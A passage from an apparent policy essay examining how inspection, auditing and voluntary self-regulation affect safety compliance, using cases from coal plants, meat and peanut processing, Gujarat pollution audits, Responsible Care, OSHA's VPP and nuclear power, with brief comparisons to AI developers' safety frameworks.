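Plants generated somewhat less electricity by the end, but sulfur dioxide per gigawatt-hour still fell by about 35%. Plant closures can't explain the drop, because Zhang and colleagues took their list from plants still burning coal in 2019. EDGI's *A New Wave of Air Toxics Demands Real Enforcement* also describes a large drop since 2001 in the estimated health risk from toxic air pollution, though some of that drop came when factories closed or shrank in the 2008 recession.

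Changes in equipment and fuel probably explain much of the improvement at coal plants. Most of the fall in sulfur dioxide emissions came within two years, and then they levelled off, as they would after a one-time change. A federal rule on mercury and acid gases took effect in 2015, and many plants complied using equipment that also removes sulfur dioxide. New rules can therefore reduce pollution while the agency that enforces them shrinks.

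State regulators are also part of the explanation. They do nearly all the routine checks, so a one-third cut in federal inspections reduces the total only slightly. Permits help too. A large plant needs a permit that sets out its limits, and it must certify every year that it has complied. A manager who signs a false certificate takes a personal risk that doesn't depend on the next inspection. Some companies also aim to pollute less than the law allows.

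Better targeting could in principle have made up for the lost inspections. Johnson and colleagues' results for OSHA suggest that an agency that chose its targets well could prevent as many injuries with about half the visits. But cutting inspections does not by itself improve targeting, and the emissions data provide no evidence that the EPA's targeting improved.

The falling totals are weaker evidence about uninspected firms than they appear. Sensors measure sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides continuously, so the decline in these pollutants shows little about the processes that only an inspector would check. Haze around the same plants fell by only about 7% between the first and last of these winters. This is partly because much of the haze comes from elsewhere, but firms may also have relaxed their particulate controls. Pollution might also have fallen faster if the EPA had kept its inspectors.

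The decline in enforcement has since steepened. In 2025 the Justice Department filed only 16 civil complaints against polluters on the EPA's behalf, 76% fewer than in the first year of the Biden administration, according to an Environmental Integrity Project analysis reported by Reuters (2026). EDGI found that the EPA also carried out fewer inspections "across the board" in the first year of Trump's second term than under Biden, and that 71% of the cases it both opened and settled that year carried no penalty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* covers 24 measures of enforcement, including inspections. In 2025, seven were at their lowest in 20 years, and another seven were at their second lowest, above only the first year of the pandemic.

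The EPA (2026) describes its results for the year as strong, with 2,127 civil cases concluded, the most in nine years. Cases can take years to conclude, so the total partly reflects earlier inspections. Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* also notes that the agency's financial year began more than three months before the change of president. In Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*, Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under Obama, attributed 93% of the year's civil penalties to the Biden administration.

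During the furlough in January 2019, a plant manager could expect the inspectors back within weeks, with their powers intact. Now both the chance of a visit and the likely penalty have fallen, with no date set for a return to earlier levels. The longer this lasts, the more likely firms are to take it into account when deciding whether to replace equipment or fill a vacancy in the safety department.

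### Running costs and installed equipment

The processes that lapsed quickly were ones a manager could skip to save money the same day and restart as soon as an inspector was due. Running a precipitator costs money every hour, and testing a smokestack takes a crew's time. Neither leaves a continuous record that would later reveal a lapse. The Chinese plants' month of cleaner operation was just as easy to reverse.

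Other responses to enforcement are much harder to undo. Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng (2024) studied how American power companies responded when the EPA identified a violation. Some plants burned less coal or generated less electricity, which they could reverse within a day. But plants also installed scrubbers, upgraded their pollution controls and bought more efficient generators. An efficient generator saves fuel whether or not the EPA is open, so its owner has no reason to get rid of it.

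Whether firms keep using installed safety equipment after inspections stop depends on the cost of running it. A guard bolted to a power press protects the operator's hands at no further cost, and removing it takes time. It should therefore stay in place unless it slows production and workers take it off. Even once installed, a precipitator or scrubber protects people only while someone pays to run it.

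Plants apparently kept their scrubbers running during the furlough, which suggests that continuous monitoring can deter violations for a while without inspectors, but only because someone will eventually read the data. Thirty days of good behaviour, with the EPA due back, can't show how plants would treat their sensors if nobody were ever going to check.

The weekly brake test on a power press is one of the vulnerable processes. It takes up working time, gives no protection the following week, and creates no record. The same is largely true of testing an AI model before release, which takes staff time and computing power and can delay a launch, although the developer may keep the results. Firms might not drop such routines as soon as inspections end, because skipping a cheap test may save too little for a manager to bother. The coal plants, by contrast, could immediately cut a large, obvious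 expense.

A plant that stops spending on maintenance can look well run for years while its equipment wears out. If inspections ended for good, injury and pollution figures for the first few years would mostly reflect what firms had bought while inspectors were still coming.

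## Permanent inspectors, occasional visits and auditors paid by the firm

Like the weekly brake test, many of the routines food firms depend on are easy to skip without leaving a trace. One example is scrubbing the slicers every night. Governments inspect some food firms every working day and others once in five years, so the industry is good for comparing kinds of inspection. Many food firms must also write down their own safety process, in a form that resembles an AI developer's framework.

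### A hazard plan that the firm writes and the law requires

The written process is called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army, because testing enough of the astronauts' food to be sure it was safe would have used up most of it. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then required HACCP plans in meat and poultry plants, starting with the largest in 1998.

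A firm that makes cooked ham begins by listing what could make the ham dangerous, such as bacteria in the raw meat. It then picks the steps where it can control each hazard, in this case cooking, and sets a limit for each step. The centre of every ham might have to reach 71°C. The firm's plan specifies who takes the temperature and how often. It also requires staff to hold any batch that falls short, cook it again or destroy it, and find out what went wrong. The firm keeps logs, and someone has to review them and check the thermometers.

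In an AI framework, the capability threshold corresponds to the temperature limit, the evaluation to the measurement, and the promised consequence to the rule about holding the batch. In both cases the firm chooses its own limits, and USDA doesn't approve a HACCP plan before it takes effect. But a meat plant must have a plan, follow it and show its records to an inspector, who can stop the product from leaving. The first AI developers to write frameworks had none of those obligations.

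A plant can also follow its HACCP plan exactly and still miss contamination. *Listeria*, a bacterium that grows at refrigerator temperatures, usually reaches deli meat after cooking, from a dirty slicer, a drain or dripping condensation. A plant can record 71°C for every ham while water from a mouldy ceiling falls on the finished product. Plants guard against this mainly by cleaning, which is much harder than cooking to track with a single number.

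### From every shift to every five years

US law sets very different inspection frequencies for different kinds of food:

| Place | How often inspectors come | Visits in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouses | Present throughout, examining every carcass | Continuous |
| Meat and poultry processing plants | At least once per shift | About 2,500, with one shift a day |
| Other food plants classed as high-risk | At least once every three years | About 3 |
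| Remaining food plants | At least once every five years | 2 |
| Restaurants in Los Angeles County | Two or three times a year | 20 to 30 |

The intervals for other food plants come from the 2011 Food Safety Modernization Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces with help from the states. The Government Accountability Office reported in January 2025 that the FDA had been missing its inspection targets since 2018. The restaurant figure is the county's practice, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The division between the agencies reflects history more than risk. A factory that makes frozen pepperoni pizza gets a USDA inspector every day, while one that makes only cheese pizza may go years without an FDA inspection.

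A meat plant can't sell meat without USDA's mark of inspection, so it has to stop production if the inspectors leave. Coal plants could save money while inspectors were away during the January 2019 government shutdown, but meat plants would have had to close. USDA's meat inspectors therefore worked through the shutdown without pay. The FDA suspended routine inspections of other food plants, then brought some unpaid staff back in mid-January to visit the riskiest ones.

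Nobody seems to have published a well-designed study of whether food plants let their routines slip during that shutdown or during the pandemic. The shutdown was probably too short to show much, since five weeks is about 3% of a three-year inspection interval, and no instrument records how clean a slicer is the way a satellite records haze. In March 2020 the FDA stopped most routine inspections for about four months, but the pandemic changed nearly everything else too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 26% fewer infections from common foodborne germs in 2020 than in an average year from 2017 to 2019. Restaurants had closed and people were avoiding doctors, so we can't tell from that figure what uninspected factories were doing.

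### Grade cards in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county passed an ordinance to put inspection results in restaurant windows, and from January 1998 inspectors issued each restaurant a card with an A, B or C. Inspectors had already been visiting and scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

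Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the years before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced and estimated that the cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so the researchers also checked hospital records. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California, and Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

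The hospital result became famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and people cited the result in 61% of the local debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, could find. Ho and colleagues had wanted to build on it for a grading experiment in Seattle. When they collected more years of data, they found that southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the cards appeared. Contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch, were the main cause. Illness was already falling when grading began, and it fell just as far in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants:

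| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. They found an apparent effect of about the same size, though none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

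In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) reported that the decline in Los Angeles still stood out against central and northern California, but not against the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. That is possible, since a press release about one workplace can change how neighbouring workplaces behave. But Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, pointed out that the supposed effect covered ten counties and more than 55,000 square miles, and appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. That timing is hard to explain because, by Jin and Leslie's own figures, Los Angeles restaurants had no card for about 85% of that quarter, as an inspector had to visit them first.

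The outbreak is the better explanation, and the 20% figure should be dropped from the case for grading. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which may well be right. But without the hospital data, it is again unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from lenient marking. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, and either could explain that increase. Ho had raised similar doubts in *Fudging the Nudge*, which covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how grading worked.

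Some of the reduction in illness credited to the cards may have come from an internal safety process. After the outbreak, Californian egg producers began testing for salmonella, vaccinating hens and using HACCP plans. Ho and colleagues think this programme probably did much to reduce illness. The producers had a strong reason to act because the outbreak threatened their business.

### What an inspector notices

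The number of violations inspectors cite depends partly on their schedule. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations if the last place they visited was in bad shape, and fewer as the day wore on. The decline was 3.2% with each further inspection, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. If that compounds, the fifth restaurant of the day gets about 12% fewer citations than it would have if inspected first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations on visits likely to keep them at work late.

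These effects are modest, and an agency can reduce them by changing the schedule, for example by sending inspectors to the riskiest kitchens first thing in the morning. Reminders help too. When Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device listing 1,000 possible violations, they detected 11% more violations, according to Jin and Lee (2013) in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*.

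Familiarity is a bigger worry for permanent inspection. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, compared what Florida inspectors found on their second visit to a restaurant with what a new inspector found next. After adjusting for how strict each inspector was, they estimated that the new inspector reported 13–18% more violations, probably because people look harder at a place they haven't seen before. Familiarity could also explain some of the drop in violations at a factory's second OSHA inspection, but only a small part, because the number halved.

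If an inspector's attention slips by the second visit, it could slip much further by the five-hundredth. An inspector who walks through the same meat plant every day may stop noticing the condensation on the ceiling, but she also knows the plant far better than a visitor does and can tell when something has changed. Jin and Lee's recommendation to rotate inspectors makes sense, but their percentages come from restaurants and may not apply to meat plants.

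### Sixty-nine records at Jarratt

The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, made liverwurst, ham and other deli meats. State inspectors worked there on behalf of USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). They recorded 69 violations in the year to 2 August 2024, about one every five days, so inattention was not the main problem. ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* describes records of mould on a ceiling, puddles of blood on the floor and a rancid smell in a cooler. Meat+Poultry reports that the known problems went back to 2022.

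A specialist team from FSIS had also carried out a fuller assessment of the plant in 2022. In the final paragraph, quoted by the food-poisoning lawyer Bill Marler in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022*, the team warned that the problems could affect the plant's ability to make safe food if it did not deal with them properly. Two sentences later, the team wrote, "No follow up visit is necessary."

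When an inspector records a violation at a meat plant, the firm must take corrective action. Officials told ABC News that Boar's Head had done this as the rules required, so each record could be closed even though more violations followed. Inspectors can link repeated violations to show that the fixes aren't working, and FSIS can then suspend inspection, which shuts the plant. ABC News found no enforcement action against Boar's Head in the federal reports it checked.

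The events that closed the plant began outside it, when Maryland's health department found *Listeria* in a Boar's Head product in July 2024 while investigating an outbreak. FSIS staff arrived at Jarratt on 22 July and spent two days taking samples, according to a timeline on LexBlog. FSIS suspended the plant at the end of the month, after the first deaths. The outbreak made 61 people ill and killed ten of them, and Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat. According to Fortune (2025), USDA later concluded that "inadequate sanitation practices" had contributed to the outbreak, and mentioned product residue and condensation.

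Expected penalties gave Boar's Head little reason to comply. An inspector came every day and was very likely to catch a violation, but the penalty was close to nothing. USDA cannot fine a meat plant. Its strongest sanction is suspension, which puts hundreds of people out of work and which an agency will hesitate to use over a dirty floor. Between a written violation and suspension, USDA could do little that would have cost the firm money. A bad record also did not reliably lead to harsher penalties, the way it does for a high priority violator under the Clean Air Act, so the 69th violation carried about the same penalty as the first.

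A factory inspected daily will collect more violation records than one the FDA visits every three years, so the count alone doesn't prove that this plant was exceptionally bad. The inspectors' descriptions are more damning than the count. The case shows that a cleaning routine can decay even with an inspector present if the firm can answer each finding with a small repair and carry on, though a single disaster can't show that daily inspection does no good elsewhere.

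FSIS (2025) reviewed its own part in the outbreak, including its sampling, training and supervision of state inspectors. It has since changed how it oversees *Listeria*, and *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) describes one of the latest steps. More testing would help detect a hazard that nobody can see, but it doesn't by itself determine what happens to a plant with dozens of visible violations. The outbreak's effect on the company seems to have been uneven. Particle News (2025) reports that inspectors found meat residue, blocked drains and condensation at Boar's Head plants in three states in the first half of 2025, when the company was under more scrutiny than ever.

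### A "superior" plant in Georgia

The Peanut Corporation of America processed peanuts in Blakely, Georgia, and sold them to makers of biscuits, snack bars and ice cream. Government inspectors came only occasionally, so large customers such as Kellogg relied on a private audit. In March 2008 an auditor from the American Institute of Baking rated the plant "superior". Within a year, salmonella from the company's peanuts had made more than 700 people ill in 46 states and may have contributed to nine deaths.

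In March 2009, the New York Times described the audit. The Peanut Corporation paid for it and knew when the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to cover a plant that handled millions of pounds of peanuts a month. He specialized in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella, and the audit didn't require him to test for it.

Nestlé, by contrast, sent its own auditors to Blakely in 2002 and to the company's Texas plant in 2006, and both times it decided not to buy. Those auditors worked for the firm that would have to recall its products if the peanuts were contaminated. The visits took place years apart, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a private auditor can find serious problems when the client wants to know about them.

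State inspectors had also visited Blakely on the FDA's behalf and found nothing that stopped production. They had not seen the most important evidence, the company's own test results, which the FDA used a law against bioterrorism to get when it investigated in January 2009. The tests had found salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, and the company had shipped the peanuts anyway, sometimes after a second test came back clean. A jury convicted the company's former head, Stewart Parnell, in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

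The firm's safety process had therefore decayed in a way an outsider could easily miss. Staff still took samples and the laboratory reported results, but a positive result no longer stopped a shipment. An auditor who asked only whether the plant tested for salmonella would have learned that it did. To find the fault, he would have had to compare the positive results with the shipping records. The 2011 food safety law made this comparison easier for government inspectors by requiring most food plants to write a hazard plan and by widening the FDA's access to their records.

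The Blakely plant paid for its audit, which was also announced in advance, short, and done by someone with the wrong expertise. This one case can't show which of those faults mattered most, or whether an auditor with more time would have been willing to fail a paying client.

### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit. Since 1996 the state had required certain heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, as companies do for financial audits and as AI developers can when they commission an outside assessment.

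*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile mill. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

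Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random. For these factories:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditor's readings;
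- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges check some of those factories too, without warning the auditors, to see how honestly the auditors were reporting.

The auditors hired by the factories did not report honestly. For particulates from boiler chimneys, they reported that 93% of readings were within the legal limit, and 73% fell in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit and only 19% fell in that band. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run cleaner that day, which would explain some of the gap. But it wouldn't explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit,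 or why the colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors did. Invented readings would explain both, because an auditor who makes up a number has reason to pick one that passes without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported higher pollution at factories that weren't their clients, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest. Some misreporting remained. Auditors under the new system put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there.

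The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. The researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audit visit, so the factories were not just cleaning up for the auditor. Honest reports led to cuts because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten, usually for a large breach. The reports at Jarratt were also candid, but they led to little action.

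Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a flat fee and no re-checks could still take bribes, and one who faces re-checks but depends on the factory for next year's contract still gains by being lenient. Their data suggest that the accuracy bonus in the second year improved reporting further, though they did not assign it at random.

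Some of the same factories were also in a second experiment, which the team published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The regulator doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra inspections accomplished so little because they were assigned at random, and that inspectors were better at finding the extreme polluters the regulator was prepared to punish when they chose which factories to visit. In Gujarat, changing whom the auditor worked for did more than doubling government inspections.

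The new audit system cost about 21,000 rupees (around $420) more per factory each year in auditors' fees, plus the cost of re-checks. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved a version of the system in 2012 but did not introduce it until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of reports since then, and auditors and factories have now had more than a decade to find ways around the system, compared with two years in the experiment.

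## When safety programmes are voluntary

Meat plants have to write a hazard plan, and the factories in Gujarat had to hire an auditor. Some firms also adopt safety programmes that no law requires. If these programmes last, firms must have reasons besides the law to keep them going.

Firms in the same industry share a reputation, which is the most obvious reason for them to run voluntary safety programmes. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so careful companies' reputations suffered too.

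Firms may also hope for lighter regulation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a plant certified as "clean" can delay inspections and possible fines. After an accident, membership of a programme may help a firm persuade a court that it followed accepted practice. Large customers sometimes insist on a programme, as food companies did with private audits. Employers in a US workplace programme expect lower premiums for workers' compensation insurance, fewer absences and lower staff turnover, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009).

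Only some of these reasons keep a programme running after a firm has joined. A firm gets the good name, the defence in court and the delayed inspection by being a member. It gains nothing more by doing the work unless someone outside can tell whether it has. Insurance premiums do reward the work, because they fall only if fewer people make claims. But premiums based on past claims give a firm little reason to prevent a disaster it has never had.

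Membership also tempts companies to leave the effort to others. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers. A company that buys $1 million of cleaner equipment pays the full bill but shares the improved reputation with its competitors. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified this kind of collective action problem in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme.

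### Responsible Care before outside checks

The main American chemical trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member company to take part. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and dealings with customers and neighbours. Each company chose its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its progress, signed by its chief executive.

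The codes specified what companies had to do but not how much they had to achieve. One called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of their study.

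King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using the reports on toxic emissions that American plants must file with the EPA. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

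Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing outside attention to them.

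The finding that members improved more slowly is tentative. When the researchers compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. But membership did not speed up improvement in any of these tests.

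Companies chose whether to join, so members may have faced harder pollution problems than non-members, or may have been planning to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by using conditions at a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Pollution at plants like the Louisiana one should therefore show the programme's own effect.

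Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would have offset nearly four years of that decline.

The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no clear change in pollution on average and increases of 7–9% in only some calculations. In that version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also report that, before any adjustment, weighted air pollution per worker fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% at others. Members started out dirtier, and dirty plants tend to improve faster, so the raw comparison probably favours members. The method also assumes that companies such as Dow don't apply what they learn at a plant in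 New Jersey to one in Louisiana. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is fairly good, but the evidence that it increased pollution is weaker.

Researchers disagree about other voluntary pollution programmes too. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that find them quite effective and others that find them useless or harmful.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied much the same plants and years and found that joining reduced members' accidents. The association was just as lenient about accidents as about pollution, so its sanctions can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that companies had a selfish reason to follow good advice about preventing explosions, because an explosion wrecks their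 own equipment and injures their own staff, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

### Certification by outside auditors

Critics of the programme influenced its rules. In 2002 an industry representative responded to the research by pointing out that the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

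Certification made it harder for a company to sign a flattering assessment without evidence to support it. But the certifier mainly checks whether the company has a working management system, so it can approve a plant's procedure for reducing waste even if waste has not fallen. The company also hires the certifier, the same arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. Certification addressed an obvious weakness, but it is not a proven remedy, because there is much less evidence on whether it reduced pollution than there is on the years before it.

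### Companies that report their own violations

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced penalties for firms that look for their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Some firms also promise to keep checking themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when such promises led to better compliance at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

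Plants were more likely to follow through on their voluntary promises if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Both findings can hold because close surveillance and an explicit threat give a firm different reasons to volunteer. A firm that promises in order to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted as soon as it signs. One that volunteers without being threatened may care more about the result, and regular inspection makes it harder for that firm to neglect the work.

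Plants with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, so the approach worked worst at the plants that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Regulators tend to inspect self-reporting firms less. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and judged that the lighter scrutiny was warranted. But in a 2008 version of the study, they found strong evidence of improvement at plants with clean records and none at plants with a history of problems.

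The reward of lighter inspection could still undo some of the benefit. In a model by Stafford (2008), firms that expect lenient treatment for reporting themselves do more to find and fix accidental violations, but under some conditions they also break more rules deliberately. A plant might report a leaking valve, earn a few years of light inspection and use that time to save money on its filters. If regulators stop visiting a plant because it has promised to police itself, they also remove the surveillance that made such promises more reliable.

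### Workplaces excused from routine inspection

OSHA has run a programme of this kind, the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), since 1982. A workplace that joins is exempt from routine inspections, though OSHA still inspects it after deaths, serious injuries and complaints. To get in, a workplace needs a thorough safety system and an injury rate below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff usually spend about four days checking the workplace. OSHA then reviews members of the main tier, called Star, on site every three to five years, and they assess themselves every year in between.

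Members reported an injury rate 53% below the industry average in 2024, across 1,006 workplaces outside construction, according to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*. But OSHA accepts only workplaces with low injury rates, so members would have below-average rates even if the programme had no effect. When GAO reviewed the programme in 2009, OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. It had paid for a survey of members, but only 34% completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. Witnesses at a later congressional hearing praised the programme but asked for more scientific evaluation, according to Safety+Health's *VPP praised during House hearing, but stakeholders urge caution*.

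The injury rates themselves are doubtful. At 35% of the sampled workplaces with usable data, GAO found that the rates members reported differed from those OSHA noted on site. One workplace had reported no injuries when its true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's targets to press them not to report injuries. Others worried that workplaces let their standards slip once OSHA had approved them, a decline one would expect when the next full review is years away.

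OSHA was also slow to remove workplaces that no longer qualified. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member workplaces. Five of these workplaces left the programme and OSHA put another five on one-year conditional status, but it allowed 17 to stay until their next scheduled review. Three fatal accidents had occurred at one of the 17.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found similar problems four years later. Of 1,834 members, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average. OSHA had cited another 79 for serious, wilful or repeated violations after deaths, severe injuries or complaints. These two groups made up 13% of members, and most stayed in the programme. OSHA was late reviewing another 200. Its rules allowed a workplace with a high injury rate to stay in for up to six years.

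OSHA replied that injury rates are only one sign of a good safety system and that the vast majority of members were exemplary. This is a fair point, because far more than 9% of ordinary workplaces must have above-average injury rates, and a small workplace can exceed the average through bad luck. Yet a programme that exempts workplaces from routine inspection needs to detect the ones that get worse, and both reviews found that OSHA often failed to act when it detected them. In June 2026 OSHA added an "Elite" title for workplaces with at least 15 consecutive years as Star members, according to its *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026). The title gives established members another honour to work for, but long membership is little evidence of good safety if the periodic reviews are weak.

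The EPA ran a similar programme called Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Plants with good compliance records promised to reduce their environmental impact further than the law required, and in return the EPA treated them as a low priority for routine inspection. The plants chose their own goals and reported their own progress. The EPA had meant to single out the best plants but instead attracted those that most wanted recognition. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash later found that members stood out for their enthusiasm for public outreach rather than for better environmental performance.

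### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, spend days watching operators and maintenance crews at work. They grade each plant, and INPO presents the results privately to the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who understand the grade.

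Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had made nuclear plants much safer. His title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. They were also tied together financially, because federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer considered INPO's grades when it set premiums, so a poor grade cost a company money even if nothing had gone wrong. This solved the usual problem with insuring against rare disasters, which is that the insurer has to wait for claims before it can charge for poor practice.

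INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on support from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the plant for years, but embarrassment in front of other executives had not been enough to make its owner fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the owner's directors much harder, and the company's top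 management changed.

It is difficult to measure how much of the improvement in nuclear safety was due to INPO, because every operator joined at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's record also does not show that a safety process can survive without inspection, since INPO's own teams inspect the plants more closely than most government inspectors do.

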